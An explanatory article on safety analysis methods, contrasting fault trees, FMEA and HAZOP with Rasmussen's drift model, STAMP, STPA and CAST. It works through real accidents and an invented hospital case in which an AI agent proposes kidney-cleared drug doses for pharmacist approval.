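# STAMP, STPA, Safety-II and FRAM: Safety Analysis for Systems of People and Agents

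## Why did safety analysis move beyond component failure?

Engineers use safety analysis to work out how a system could cause harm, so that they can change it before it does. For much of the twentieth century, they looked mainly for parts that could break and operators who could make mistakes. Proponents of two later approaches, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and Safety-II, look for danger in how people, machines and organisations interact. The method closely associated with STAMP is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), and the one closely associated with Safety-II is FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method).

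A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as injury or death. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also counts pollution, property damage and leaked information, if those people care about them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. The handbook gives the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard because the plant's engineers can control it, even though whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and the distance to the closest town, which they can't control.

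An accident model is the set of assumptions about how accidents happen on which a method of analysis is built. A sociotechnical system, such as a hospital ward, consists of people, technology, organisations and rules that together produce a result. A human-agent system is a sociotechnical system in which people share tasks or decisions with software or robots that choose some actions themselves.

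### What the older tools look for

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one undesired event, such as an airliner crash, and works backwards to its causes, then to the causes of those causes. These form a tree, joined by AND where several faults must occur together and by OR where one is enough. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the technique in 1962 for the Minuteman missile. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1981, three trees were enough for an overview of the whole missile system, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a "fault launch". If each basic fault has a known probability, the analyst multiplies the probabilities joined by AND and, when they are small, adds those joined by OR. The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent.

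Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the component to the system. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out how each failure would affect the system. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives an example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. If the system failed only when both amplifiers failed independently, the probability would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. But a short circuit in either amplifier is enough to bring the system down. Shorts make up 5% of amplifier failures, and a cautious analyst counts another 5%, in assorted modes, as equally serious. Each amplifier then contributes 10⁻³ × 0.10 = 10⁻⁴, and the pair 2 × 10⁻⁴, two hundred times the first figure. The increase comes entirely from listing the failure modes, and the calculation omits any mode that the analyst does not list.

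NASA relied on FMEA for decades. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation of the odds of getting Apollo astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative methods. It adopted fault trees and probabilistic assessment in earnest only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

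The chemical industry commonly uses the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's design section by section and considers what would happen if a quantity departed from its intended value, for example if there were no flow in a pipe or too much pressure in a vessel. The team therefore finds problems that involve no broken part. But because the team looks for departures from the design intention, flaws in the intention itself are harder to see.

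Outside engineering, the best-known model of accidents is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. It compares an organisation's defences to slices of cheese with holes that shift and change size. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a nurse picking up the wrong drug. Others are latent failures, which may have been present for months, such as the decision to store two drugs in similar packaging side by side. The model drew investigators' attention from the person who made the last error to the managers and designers whose earlier decisions contributed to it. Leveson and Thomas nonetheless class it with the domino model, as another that treats an accident as a chain of failures. This somewhat understates what latent failures add to the model, though the usual drawing does omit any effect of one defence on another.

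According to Leveson and Thomas, these tools all rely on decomposition. The analyst takes the system apart, studies the pieces or events separately and puts the results back together. This works if each part operates independently, behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and isn't in a feedback loop, and if the analyst can examine interactions between parts one pair at a time. These conditions held well enough for electromechanical equipment.

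Specialists in the older methods knew the limits of those methods. The *Fault Tree Handbook* warns that when subsystems from different contractors are combined, failure modes may appear that nobody could see in the separate parts. It also gives a numerical example of the error from leaving events out. Suppose an analyst considers only events with a probability of about 10⁻³, adds a backup and calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. If events just outside the boundary of the study have a probability of 10⁻⁴, the system is a hundred times less safe than calculated.

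### Harm without a broken part

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is the standard example of an accident in which every component worked as specified. The lander had to slow its fall with descent engines and shut them off at touchdown, which sensors in its legs were meant to detect. No telemetry came back from the descent, but Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes the sequence that investigators judged most probable. The legs deployed as planned, the footpad sensors picked up a vibration within their design specification, a momentary signal went to the computer as required, and the computer shut down the engines as specified. The lander was then about 40 metres up, and it hit the surface at some 80 kilometres an hour.

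Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, but nobody had written that into the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its developers had started it early to spread the load on the processor, and each choice was defensible in its own context.

A fault tree could in principle have caught this problem. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* defines faults in a way that can include human and software errors as well as hardware failures, so an analyst could have drawn a branch for a false touchdown signal. But the analyst would have had to think of the false signal first, and looking for departures from the specification would not have revealed it, because the program met its specification. The disagreement over old and new methods is therefore mostly about what a method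 prompts people to look for, and much less about what its diagrams can represent.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026), Leveson argues that such cases have become more important since the 1970s and that the older tools' assumptions about causes are no longer complete. Software does not wear out. It does what its developers intended, but that can be unsafe in the system where it runs. Complexity and tight coupling make interactions harder to foresee. Operators, who once worked valves by following a procedure, now supervise automatic controllers and make mistakes because they misread the state of the plant. As operations grow in scale, management also plays a larger part in causing accidents.

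Her main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. Liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, and an automatic protection system closed the path to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle and the reactor burst, although no physical protection had failed before then.

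Leveson created STAMP, and her article argues for it. Her evidence for a shift in causes consists of well-documented cases rather than counts, so it is hard to tell from it how large the shift is. She does not reject the old tools. Components still fail, she calls HAZOP "very powerful", and her model includes failures as one kind of cause among several. Evidence on how the methods compare in trials comes later.

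The Moerdijk accident also involved a problem beyond engineering design, as the plant became dangerous gradually. Scientists had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. Its composition then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test, even though the change had led to similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell installations.

### Rasmussen's drift

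*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gave the best-known account of how an organisation gets into such a position. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent decades on industrial risk at the Risø National Laboratory, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third marks the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it may lead to an accident.

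Within this space people have a good deal of freedom to try things out. Rasmussen likened their small variations to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. But management's steady pressure to lower costs pushes work away from the first boundary, and people find easier ways to do their jobs, which pushes it away from the second. Both push work towards the third, so it is likely to migrate slowly towards the safety limit without anyone having decided that it should.

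Backup defences can make the drift harder to notice, because nothing visible happens when one of a plant's several layers of protection lapses. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which protections people in other departments have already neglected, and nobody sees all of them. Rasmussen traced this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment, truck companies had routinely overloaded their trucks, there were too many passengers, and operations managers had moved the ship to a new route under time pressure. Each group was saving money or time in its own work. In these conditions, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger an accident, and if it does not, another probably will later. Rasmussen therefore thought that a list of errors and violations gives designers little to work with.

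In his view, wider safety margins help less than one would hope, because people adapt and use them up, and safety campaigns work only while they last. He put more faith in making the boundary visible to the people who work near it and letting them practise coping there.

Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals. They added a marginal boundary, the line that an organisation treats as the limit of acceptable practice. When staff cross it and nothing bad happens, the line tends to move outwards gradually. They also described what happens when a hospital is completely full. In one case, a patient could not leave the operating room after surgery because the recovery room was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was waiting for a ward bed, and the patient in the ward bed was waiting for a relative to drive him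 home. The hospital ran in this state for about five weeks. Without spare beds, a delay that would otherwise affect only one ward can hold up an operating room.

The drift model explains case histories well, but managers cannot yet use it to measure how close their organisation is to the boundary. Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the real boundary lies, and in 2005 they knew of few research results on tracking a system's position. Tracking is still difficult. In software, according to Krasnovsky (2026) in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, many of the most useful signals are shares of a whole, such as how effort divides among tasks, and the parts of that whole keep changing as engineers rebuild the system.

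### Two responses

Rasmussen's paper contains early ideas behind two different programmes. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on a practitioner's blog, lists both Leveson and the resilience researcher David Woods among the people Rasmussen influenced.

Rasmussen called risk management a control task. Somebody has to keep a dangerous process within safe limits, which requires clear objectives, the means to act and accurate information about the current state. Leveson developed this idea into STAMP. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and the analyst studies who or what controls what, from the software up to the regulator.

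He also observed that people almost never follow rules exactly, because the writers of instructions cannot foresee local conditions. Civil servants can bring their offices to a halt by following every rule exactly. On this view, people need to make adjustments to get work done, but these adjustments also cause work to drift. Woods, Erik Hollnagel and others developed the study of these adjustments into resilience engineering, from which Safety-II and FRAM come. Analysts using these approaches first learn how people keep everyday work safe, because a manager who tightens the rules without knowing this may remove adjustments that were preventing accidents.

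### A hospital case

The same small system will serve to try out each method. It is invented; no actual hospital, product or patient stands behind it.

A hospital uses an AI agent to propose doses of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. When a patient's kidneys slow down, more of the drug stays in the blood, so the patient needs less of it. The agent proposes a dose for each patient, a pharmacist approves the proposals, and a nurse gives the doses. Staff take blood from every patient once a day, at 08:00, to check kidney function. The agent runs at 12:00 and uses the newest result available. The hospital's normal and busy days differ as follows.

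| | Normal day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sample | 08:00 | 08:00 |
| Laboratory result arrives | 10:00 | 13:00 |
| Agent runs | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Proposals for the pharmacist | 60 | 100 |
| Time the pharmacist has for them | 2 hours | 2 hours |

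## How does STPA find hazards in a control structure?

STPA takes its account of how accidents happen from STAMP, which Nancy Leveson developed out of frustration with her own field. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she recalls that by about 2000 engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She launched STAMP in 2004, and her 2011 book added two techniques for practitioners, according to *STPA* (2024), a guide from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. STPA is for identifying possible accidents in advance, and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is for studying accidents that have happened.

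### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and Thomas use air traffic to illustrate control of a system as a whole. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft could arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, although each flight plan might be sensible on its own. Air traffic controllers prevent this by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart, even when that means a slower route for some of them.

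The minimum distance is a safety constraint, a limit on the system's behaviour that someone or something has to enforce. Another constraint, for example, is that the pressure in a reactor must stay below a given value. STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control, which means a failure to enforce such constraints. This can happen because a valve breaks or a manager postpones maintenance.

Enforcement requires a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to the process it controls and receives feedback about the result. It chooses commands using a decision rule, which in software is an algorithm and in people comes from training, procedures and experience. It also needs a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. An operator holds this model in mind, while a program stores it as a set of values. In the STAMP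 literature, what a program "believes" means these stored values.

Real systems have several levels of such loops. A brake computer controls the brakes, pilots supervise the computer, an airline sets the pilots' procedures and a regulator oversees the airline. Each level sets limits for the level below and relies on reports from it. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a product and another for operating it, with links between them. A manufacturer has to tell its customers what quality of maintenance the safety analysis assumed, and it needs to hear from them how the product performs in use.

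Leveson uses the word "control" broadly, to include company policies, shared values and workplace culture. This lets an analyst put a relief valve and a regulator in the same diagram, but it stretches the word considerably. A policy's effect is less definite than a valve opening or sticking, because the staff of a hospital department may read the policy, agree with it and carry on as before.

A controller with a false process model can act dangerously even when nothing has broken. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the software would not deploy the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and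 hit a highway embankment. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the software had a false model of the aircraft and the pilots had a false model of the software, though each command would have been right if the model behind it had been true.

Process models often go wrong because feedback is missing. Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz gave Leveson and Thomas an example. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches slightly nose-down as it comes to a stop. The simulator's programmers had left this movement out, so pilots did not feel the stop and pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Correcting the software was a better remedy than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

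### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out loss scenarios to explain how those actions could occur. Analysts often return to an earlier step when a later one reveals something new.

The people responsible for the system name the losses. The analyst then lists the hazards, following strict rules from Leveson and Thomas. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, so "brake failure" does not qualify. It is one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who lists it at this stage may never look for the other causes. A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly, even though a flight can end in disaster. Leveson and Thomas also rule out the word "unsafe" because the analyst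 has to specify what makes the state unsafe. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards probably contains too much detail.

The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". The analyst should also add a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a device, because choosing one this early could rule out better solutions.

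The invented hospital example needs only one loss and two hazards. The treatment range is the range of drug amounts that are high enough to work but too low to do harm.

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers injury.
- H-1: The amount of the drug in a patient's blood is above the treatment range [L-1].
- H-2: The amount of the drug in a patient's blood is below the treatment range [L-1].

The brackets link each hazard to its loss, so readers can trace a later finding back to that loss. The constraints follow from the hazards. The amount must stay within the range, and if it leaves the range, staff must notice and correct it before the patient is harmed.

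### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram showing which parts of a system have authority over others. Controllers appear above what they control, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. The diagram shows functions rather than equipment, so a spoken instruction over the radio and a signal in a cable look the same. An arrow means that the design provides a way to send a command or feedback, not that the command is obeyed or the feedback is accurate. The analyst considers later what happens if the message is late, wrong or ignored.

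The smallest usable diagram has one controller, one command and one process, and the analyst adds detail from there. Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. A brake computer that has to pulse the brakes during a skid must detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. Checking each responsibility this way shows the analyst which controllers lack the information to do their job. Drawing the diagram can also reveal feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands.

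In the hospital, managers are at the top of the control structure because they decide when staff take blood, when the agent runs and how much time the pharmacist has. The pharmacist is next and can approve or reject each dose. The agent, which proposes the doses, is below the pharmacist, and the nurse, who gives the approved doses, is below the agent. The controlled process is at the bottom and is the amount of the drug in the patient's blood. Feedback about the kidneys goes up from the blood sample, through the laboratory, to the agent.

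"Propose dose" counts as a command because the agent's choice of dose takes effect unless the pharmacist stops it, which fits Leveson and Thomas's description of control as purposeful decisions made to achieve a goal. But the agent has no authority over the pharmacist, so an analyst could also reasonably draw the proposal as information going up. Leveson and Thomas add that a mislabelled arrow usually matters little, because an analyst who misses a problem among the commands will find it among the feedback in the fourth step.

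The diagram already shows a gap in the design as described, because the pharmacist can reject a dose but isn't told how old the blood result behind it is. In a real hospital, the analyst would now check the pharmacist's screen.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step the analyst takes each command in turn and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

- The controller does not give the command.
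- The controller gives the command, and this causes a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

The case in which the controller gives the command includes commands of the wrong size or direction, as when a computer brakes a vehicle too weakly or on one side only. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. They may well be, since a command is either absent or present, and a present command can be wrong only in its content, timing or duration. But a complete set of types does not guarantee a complete list of the contexts in which a command becomes dangerous. The analyst still has to think of those, and another analyst may think of different ones.

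A well-formed statement of an unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. They appear in that order in "the automatic brake controller provides the brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", where H-4.3 is deceleration after the point in the takeoff when the crew should no longer try to stop.

Beginners tend to get the context wrong. They may write that the controller brakes "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", which is a cause and belongs to the next step, or that it brakes "resulting in a collision", which is an outcome. Both versions omit the actual state of the aircraft, which designers need to know before they can rule the command out.

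For the hospital agent's command "propose dose", the analysis might look like this.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The agent does not propose a dose when the patient needs one that day | H-2 |
| Given | UCA-2: The agent proposes the usual dose when the patient's kidney function has fallen since the previous day | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-3: The agent proposes a reduced dose when the patient's kidney function has recovered | H-2 |
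| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-4: The agent proposes a dose before that day's blood result arrives, when kidney function has changed since the previous day | H-1, H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because each proposal is a single message | None |

UCA-4 partly repeats the two rows above it, but it is worth keeping because it draws attention to the timetable. The analyst should also question the empty row. If the hospital let the agent issue standing orders that ran until someone cancelled them, the agent could continue a dose for days after the patient's kidneys had slowed.

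The pharmacist's check does not remove any of these rows. Leveson and Thomas insist that STPA is a worst-case analysis. A safeguard may fail, and designers would not want the agent to propose wrong doses even if someone always caught them.

Each unsafe control action becomes a constraint on its controller, just as each hazard becomes a constraint on the system. UCA-2 becomes the constraint that the agent must not propose the usual dose when the patient's kidney function has fallen since the previous day. This is correct, but a programmer could not do much with it, because the agent can comply only if it has the right information. In the fourth step, analysts look for ways the agent could lack that information.

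### Loss scenarios

The analyst now works backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes, and also considers how a correct command could still lead to a hazard if it isn't carried out properly. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a set of workshop materials, divides the search by where in the control loop the problem arises. Klein and Holthaus work at Google, and the example concerns an engineer who keeps an online service running. A new version is harming users, and the engineer should roll it back, which means restoring the previous version.

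The problem may lie with the controller, here the engineer, who sees correct reports of errors but assumes that users are unaffected because no customer has complained, or hesitates because the company values fast releases. It may lie in the feedback, for example if the monitoring system tests the service with artificial requests that never reach the broken part. A freeze on all changes may also keep the engineer's rollback order from reaching the service. Finally, the order may reach the service but have no effect. Thomas and colleagues describe a safeguard that can cause this. If another engineer has already made an emergency repair by hand, the service no longer matches the system's records, and the system blocks the rollback to avoid overwriting the repair.

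At each of these places, Leveson and Thomas list more specific causes. A controller may lose power or receive an unsafe instruction from another controller. Its decision rule may have been wrong from the start or become wrong when conditions changed. Its process model may be wrong because feedback was incorrect, late or absent, or because the controller misread correct feedback. For instance, an aircraft's wheels can briefly stop turning during anti-skid braking while the aircraft is still moving fast. If the brake computer interprets zero wheel speed as meaning the aircraft has stopped, it will not apply the brakes.

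The analyst has to trace each scenario back to its causes. "The computer received no touchdown signal" is incomplete until the analyst has explained why, perhaps because the wheels were sliding on a wet runway and not spinning up. Leveson and Thomas also warn against simply listing factors, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power". An analyst who does this will overlook how the factors combine, and has more or less gone back to FMEA. If security matters, the analyst also asks at each point how an attacker could cause the same problem.

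In the hospital, a scenario for UCA-2 could begin on a busy day. The agent runs at 12:00, but that day's laboratory result does not arrive until 13:00, so the newest result comes from the previous morning's sample, which is 28 hours old instead of the normal four. Suppose one patient's kidneys slowed down overnight. The agent's process model still contains the previous day's figure, so it proposes the usual dose. The pharmacist has 100 proposals to review in two hours, which leaves 72 seconds for each instead of the normal two minutes, and sees nothing odd about a usual dose. The nurse gives it, the patient's kidneys clear too little of the drug, and the drug's level in the blood rises above the treatment range.

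No component failed. The laboratory was slow but delivered its result, and the agent used the newest result available, as its designers intended. The process model was out of date because the feedback was late and the decision rule did not account for the age of the result.

The analyst could not have found this from the diagram alone, because the arrows don't show times. ICAO's guide lists as a limitation of STPA that it does not address the dynamic, non-linear behaviour of complex systems, but elsewhere credits it with modelling such behaviour. The hospital case suggests that the truth is somewhere in between, since an analyst who has the timetable can write its effects into a scenario but cannot calculate them from the control structure.

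Two requirements follow from the scenario:

- R-1: The agent must not propose a dose for a patient until the result of that day's blood sample has arrived [UCA-2, UCA-3, UCA-4].
- R-2: If the result has not arrived by 12:00, the agent must inform the pharmacist which patients are waiting and when staff took their last samples [UCA-1].

The hospital needs R-2 because R-1 creates a danger. An agent that waits for a late result could leave a patient without a dose, which is UCA-1. R-2 brings in the pharmacist, who can decide whether to wait, and adds the feedback missing from the diagram.

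The two requirements could still leave the pharmacist too little time. On a busy day, all 100 proposals would now appear at 13:00. If the pharmacist's two hours begin at noon, only one hour is left, or 36 seconds per proposal. The analyst therefore has to repeat the steps for the "approve dose" command. Managers may be able to solve the problem more easily than the agent's programmers, by having blood taken earlier or changing the pharmacist's hours. The basic method analyzes commands one at a time, but researchers have extended it for controllers that work together.

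### CAST after an accident

An investigator who uses CAST draws the control structure as it stood when the accident happened and works out why it did not prevent the loss. The investigator starts at the bottom, with the physical process, and lists its failures and unsafe interactions and the physical controls that should have stopped them. Moving up the structure, the investigator then establishes each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, and the false process models and circumstances that explain those actions. Next, the investigator examines factors that affect many controllers together, such as safety culture, communication and gradual change. The investigator makes recommendations last, and these often concern missing feedback.

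In STAMP, Leveson attributes all accidents to the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them, rather than looking for a single root cause in each accident. This is close to true by definition, and its main use is to keep investigators from stopping too early. Investigators usually find a single root cause by following the chain of events back until they reach something they can label as the cause. Very often that is an operator's action because, as Rasmussen pointed out, it is hard to continue the chain back "through" a human being.

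In a more recent account, Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The lowest level contains the events that led directly to the loss. The second contains the conditions behind those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who did not notice something. The third contains the systemic factors behind those conditions, such as production pressure or weak checks on changes. Removing systemic factors prevents more losses because they recur throughout an industry, while the direct events are usually specific to one accident.

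The treatment of human error assumes that almost nobody does something at work believing it will cause an accident, so the investigator has to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. Leveson regards phrases such as "she should have" as signs of hindsight. If the hospital's patient had died, many inquiries would have stopped at the conclusion that the pharmacist should have checked the date of the blood result. An investigator using CAST would reconstruct what the pharmacist could see and what else needed attention, and would find that the pharmacist had 72 seconds for each proposal and that the screen didn't show the date. Conflicting goals and unwritten rules may also matter, as may information that was available somewhere but that the person had no practical way to observe.

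Leveson applied CAST to the Moerdijk explosion for a comparison of methods that the European Union's Major Accident Hazards Bureau led in 2016 and 2017. In STAMP's terms, the automatic protection system's command to close the path to the flare was right for one hazard, liquid in the flare, but wrong for another, the pressure of the trapped gas. The designers of the process control software had also deliberately included features that turned out to make the reaction harder for the operators to control.

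People at the plant had good reason to think that warming the reactor with ethylbenzene was harmless, because in normal production the same liquid flows over the catalyst to carry heat away. Their process model was out of date, since it described the original catalyst and not the later one.

The analysis then continues up the control structure. Shell Projects and Technology holds the licence for the process, and a predecessor of that company designed the plant in 1996. Shell Moerdijk was responsible for running it. Shell had three more plants of nearly the same kind, two in Singapore and one in China. An investigator would ask which of these organisations should have repeated the catalyst test, and how news of incidents passed between them.

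Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's finished report and could no longer obtain much of the information that CAST requires. Where information was missing, she wrote down the questions investigators would have had to ask. The analysis is therefore a useful demonstration of what CAST prompts people to look for. It is weaker as a test of the method, because she already knew the outcome and the facts came from investigators who had not used CAST.

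### Working without probabilities

STPA has no built-in way to quantify risk, which an engineer used to fault trees would expect. ICAO reports that some people see this as a hindrance. Their concern is understandable, since a hospital board with fifty scenarios and a limited budget has to decide which to deal with first.

Leveson replies that the numbers would be unreliable. To calculate the probability of a chain of failures, an analyst must assume that the failures occur at random and at a known rate, and often that they are independent. Leveson and Thomas argue that these assumptions do not hold for software and people. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, engineers had built redundant parts into the blowout preventer, a device for sealing the well, to make it very reliable. But according to Leveson, the redundancy contained design errors, and people under commercial pressure put off replacing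 the batteries. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate parts would not have accounted for either problem.

Likelihood is also hard to calculate early in a project, when teams make the most important safety decisions, because there is no detailed design yet and records from older systems help little if the new one differs much from them. Engineers then have to estimate it, and psychologists have found that people estimate the likelihood of unusual events very badly. On real projects, Leveson and Thomas have seen teams dismiss hazards as "marginal" or extremely unlikely even though STPA had found plausible ways for them to occur.

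They also mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The case shows how wrong such a figure can be, but it also shows some benefit in having one, because the malfunctions made the error obvious in a way that experience cannot do for a list of scenarios.

Leveson defines risk by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints, rather than by probability. A designer can act on this definition, for example by adding missing feedback, but it provides no obvious unit for comparing problems. Leveson and Thomas suggest prioritizing findings by the losses they lead to. This works if some findings lead to deaths and others only to late departures, but in the hospital every unsafe control action leads to L-1, so they all rank equally.

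Some invented figures illustrate this limitation. Suppose that one patient in 100 has a serious fall in kidney function between one morning's sample and the next. On a busy day with 100 patients, the agent would propose about one dangerous dose. If the proportion were one in 10,000, it would propose about one every 100 busy days. The STPA would be identical in both cases, but the hospital would treat the first as an emergency and might reasonably put the second behind other work. The analysis also wouldn't show how many of those doses the pharmacist catches, because the analyst has assumed the worst.

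Analysts can add frequencies afterwards. ICAO notes that several publications have tried to fit STPA into a wider risk assessment, and it accepts that numbers may remain valuable for the purely technical parts of a system. Leveson's objection has little force against a count of how often laboratory results arrive after noon, which the hospital can take from its own records. The objection is much stronger against an estimate of how likely the pharmacist is to overlook a wrong dose, because that would change with the workload and with how much the pharmacist had come to trust the agent from its earlier proposals.

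## How is STPA extended to teams of people and machines?

In the hospital analysis so far, the pharmacist and the agent are the same kind of box in the control structure, with feedback going in and commands coming out. This gives the analyst little help in explaining why a person might misjudge a situation. The analyst also considered commands one at a time, which makes it easy to miss dangers that arise only when several controllers act, or fail to act, together. Three of Leveson's students at MIT wrote extensions of STPA to address these problems.

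### Inside the human controller

STPA requires analysts to consider how conditions in a system lead people to make errors. But as France pointed out in *Engineering for humans* (2017), it offers little guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension, STPA-Engineering for Humans, replaces the single box that represents a person with a simple model of one. Updating the process model and choosing an action are separate steps, and the process model covers the current state of the process, how the process behaves, and the surroundings.

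In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (2016), Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, a team mostly from General Motors that included France and Thomas of MIT, demonstrated the procedure on a system that parks a car. In one unsafe control action, the driver does not brake when the  car's computer fails to react to an obstacle while parking. The analyst lists what the driver would have to know to brake: whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether something is in the car's path.

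The analyst then considers how each belief could be wrong. The driver may think the system is on when it is off, or expect it to brake by itself when it won't. The driver may also not see the obstacle, or may see it without realising that the car is going to hit it. Drivers who are aware that they're unsure whether the way is clear may stop and check, so the analyst treats that case separately from the case where the driver is confidently wrong.

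The analyst needs to explain each false belief. A driver may think the system is still on because they did not notice it switch itself off, or because they noticed the display change but did not understand it. A louder signal might help a driver who did not notice the change, but would do little for one who did not understand it.

Finally, the analyst assumes that all the driver's beliefs are true and looks for reasons the driver might still not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may decide to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to react. An analyst who looked only for false process models would miss these reasons.

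Green and colleagues compared the number of unsafe control actions in four designs, each of which gives the computer more of the task than the one before.

| What the computer handles | Driver | Computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Steering and braking | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Steering, braking, shifting and acceleration | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| All of these, plus detecting and responding to obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

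The driver's list of unsafe control actions stays about the same length as the computer does more, but its contents change. Of the driver's 44 unsafe control actions in the most automated design, 12 did not appear in the next most automated one. The totals do not show that the most automated design is the most dangerous, because they depend on how finely the analysts divided commands and contexts, and they don't measure how often unsafe actions occur. But a designer would be wrong to assume that automation had eliminated unsafe actions by the driver.

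*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) also applied the extension to the crash of Air France flight 447, to explain why unsafe pitch commands during a stall could have seemed appropriate to the pilots.

Suppose the hospital pharmacist approves the usual dose for a patient whose kidney function has declined. The pharmacist may wrongly think the blood result dates from that morning, the agent always waits for the day's result, or the laboratory is running on time. Showing the sample's date on the screen would help only if the pharmacist read it, which is less likely on a busy day. Even a pharmacist who knows the result is old may approve the dose, expecting the nurse to question anything odd.

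France's model covers only the operator. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, extended it to managers and organisations. She also wrote templates for scenarios, because engineers without training in human factors may not think of the relevant ones. In one of her examples, a patient died in a Tennessee hospital in 2017 after a nurse gave them vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed. The unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse was a "floater" who helped wherever needed and had less experience of radiology than a specialist. The electronic cabinet that dispensed the drug had undergone a hazard analysis, but the conditions in which the nurse used it had not been examined as closely. In the invented hospital, an analyst following Harrington would also ask why managers think two hours is enough for 100 proposals. The reports they receive may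 give only the monthly average.

### Coordination between controllers

A flight instructor, a trainee and an autopilot can all control the same aircraft. In *STPA based Model Of Threat And Error Management In Dual Flight* (Koglbauer, 2017), the instructor is responsible for helping the trainee keep the aircraft within safe limits and for taking over if necessary. To do this well, the instructor needs an accurate picture of the trainee as well as the aircraft. If the instructor takes over without the trainee realising, both may be pulling on the controls.

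Johnson, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), observed that when controllers depend on one another, safety depends partly on how well they coordinate. His extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps to ordinary STPA to identify how poor coordination could lead to unsafe commands. The analyst therefore has to study links between controllers that may have no authority over each other, as well as the usual arrows for commands and feedback. Johnson provides four cases of flawed coordination to guide the search for causes, along with nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

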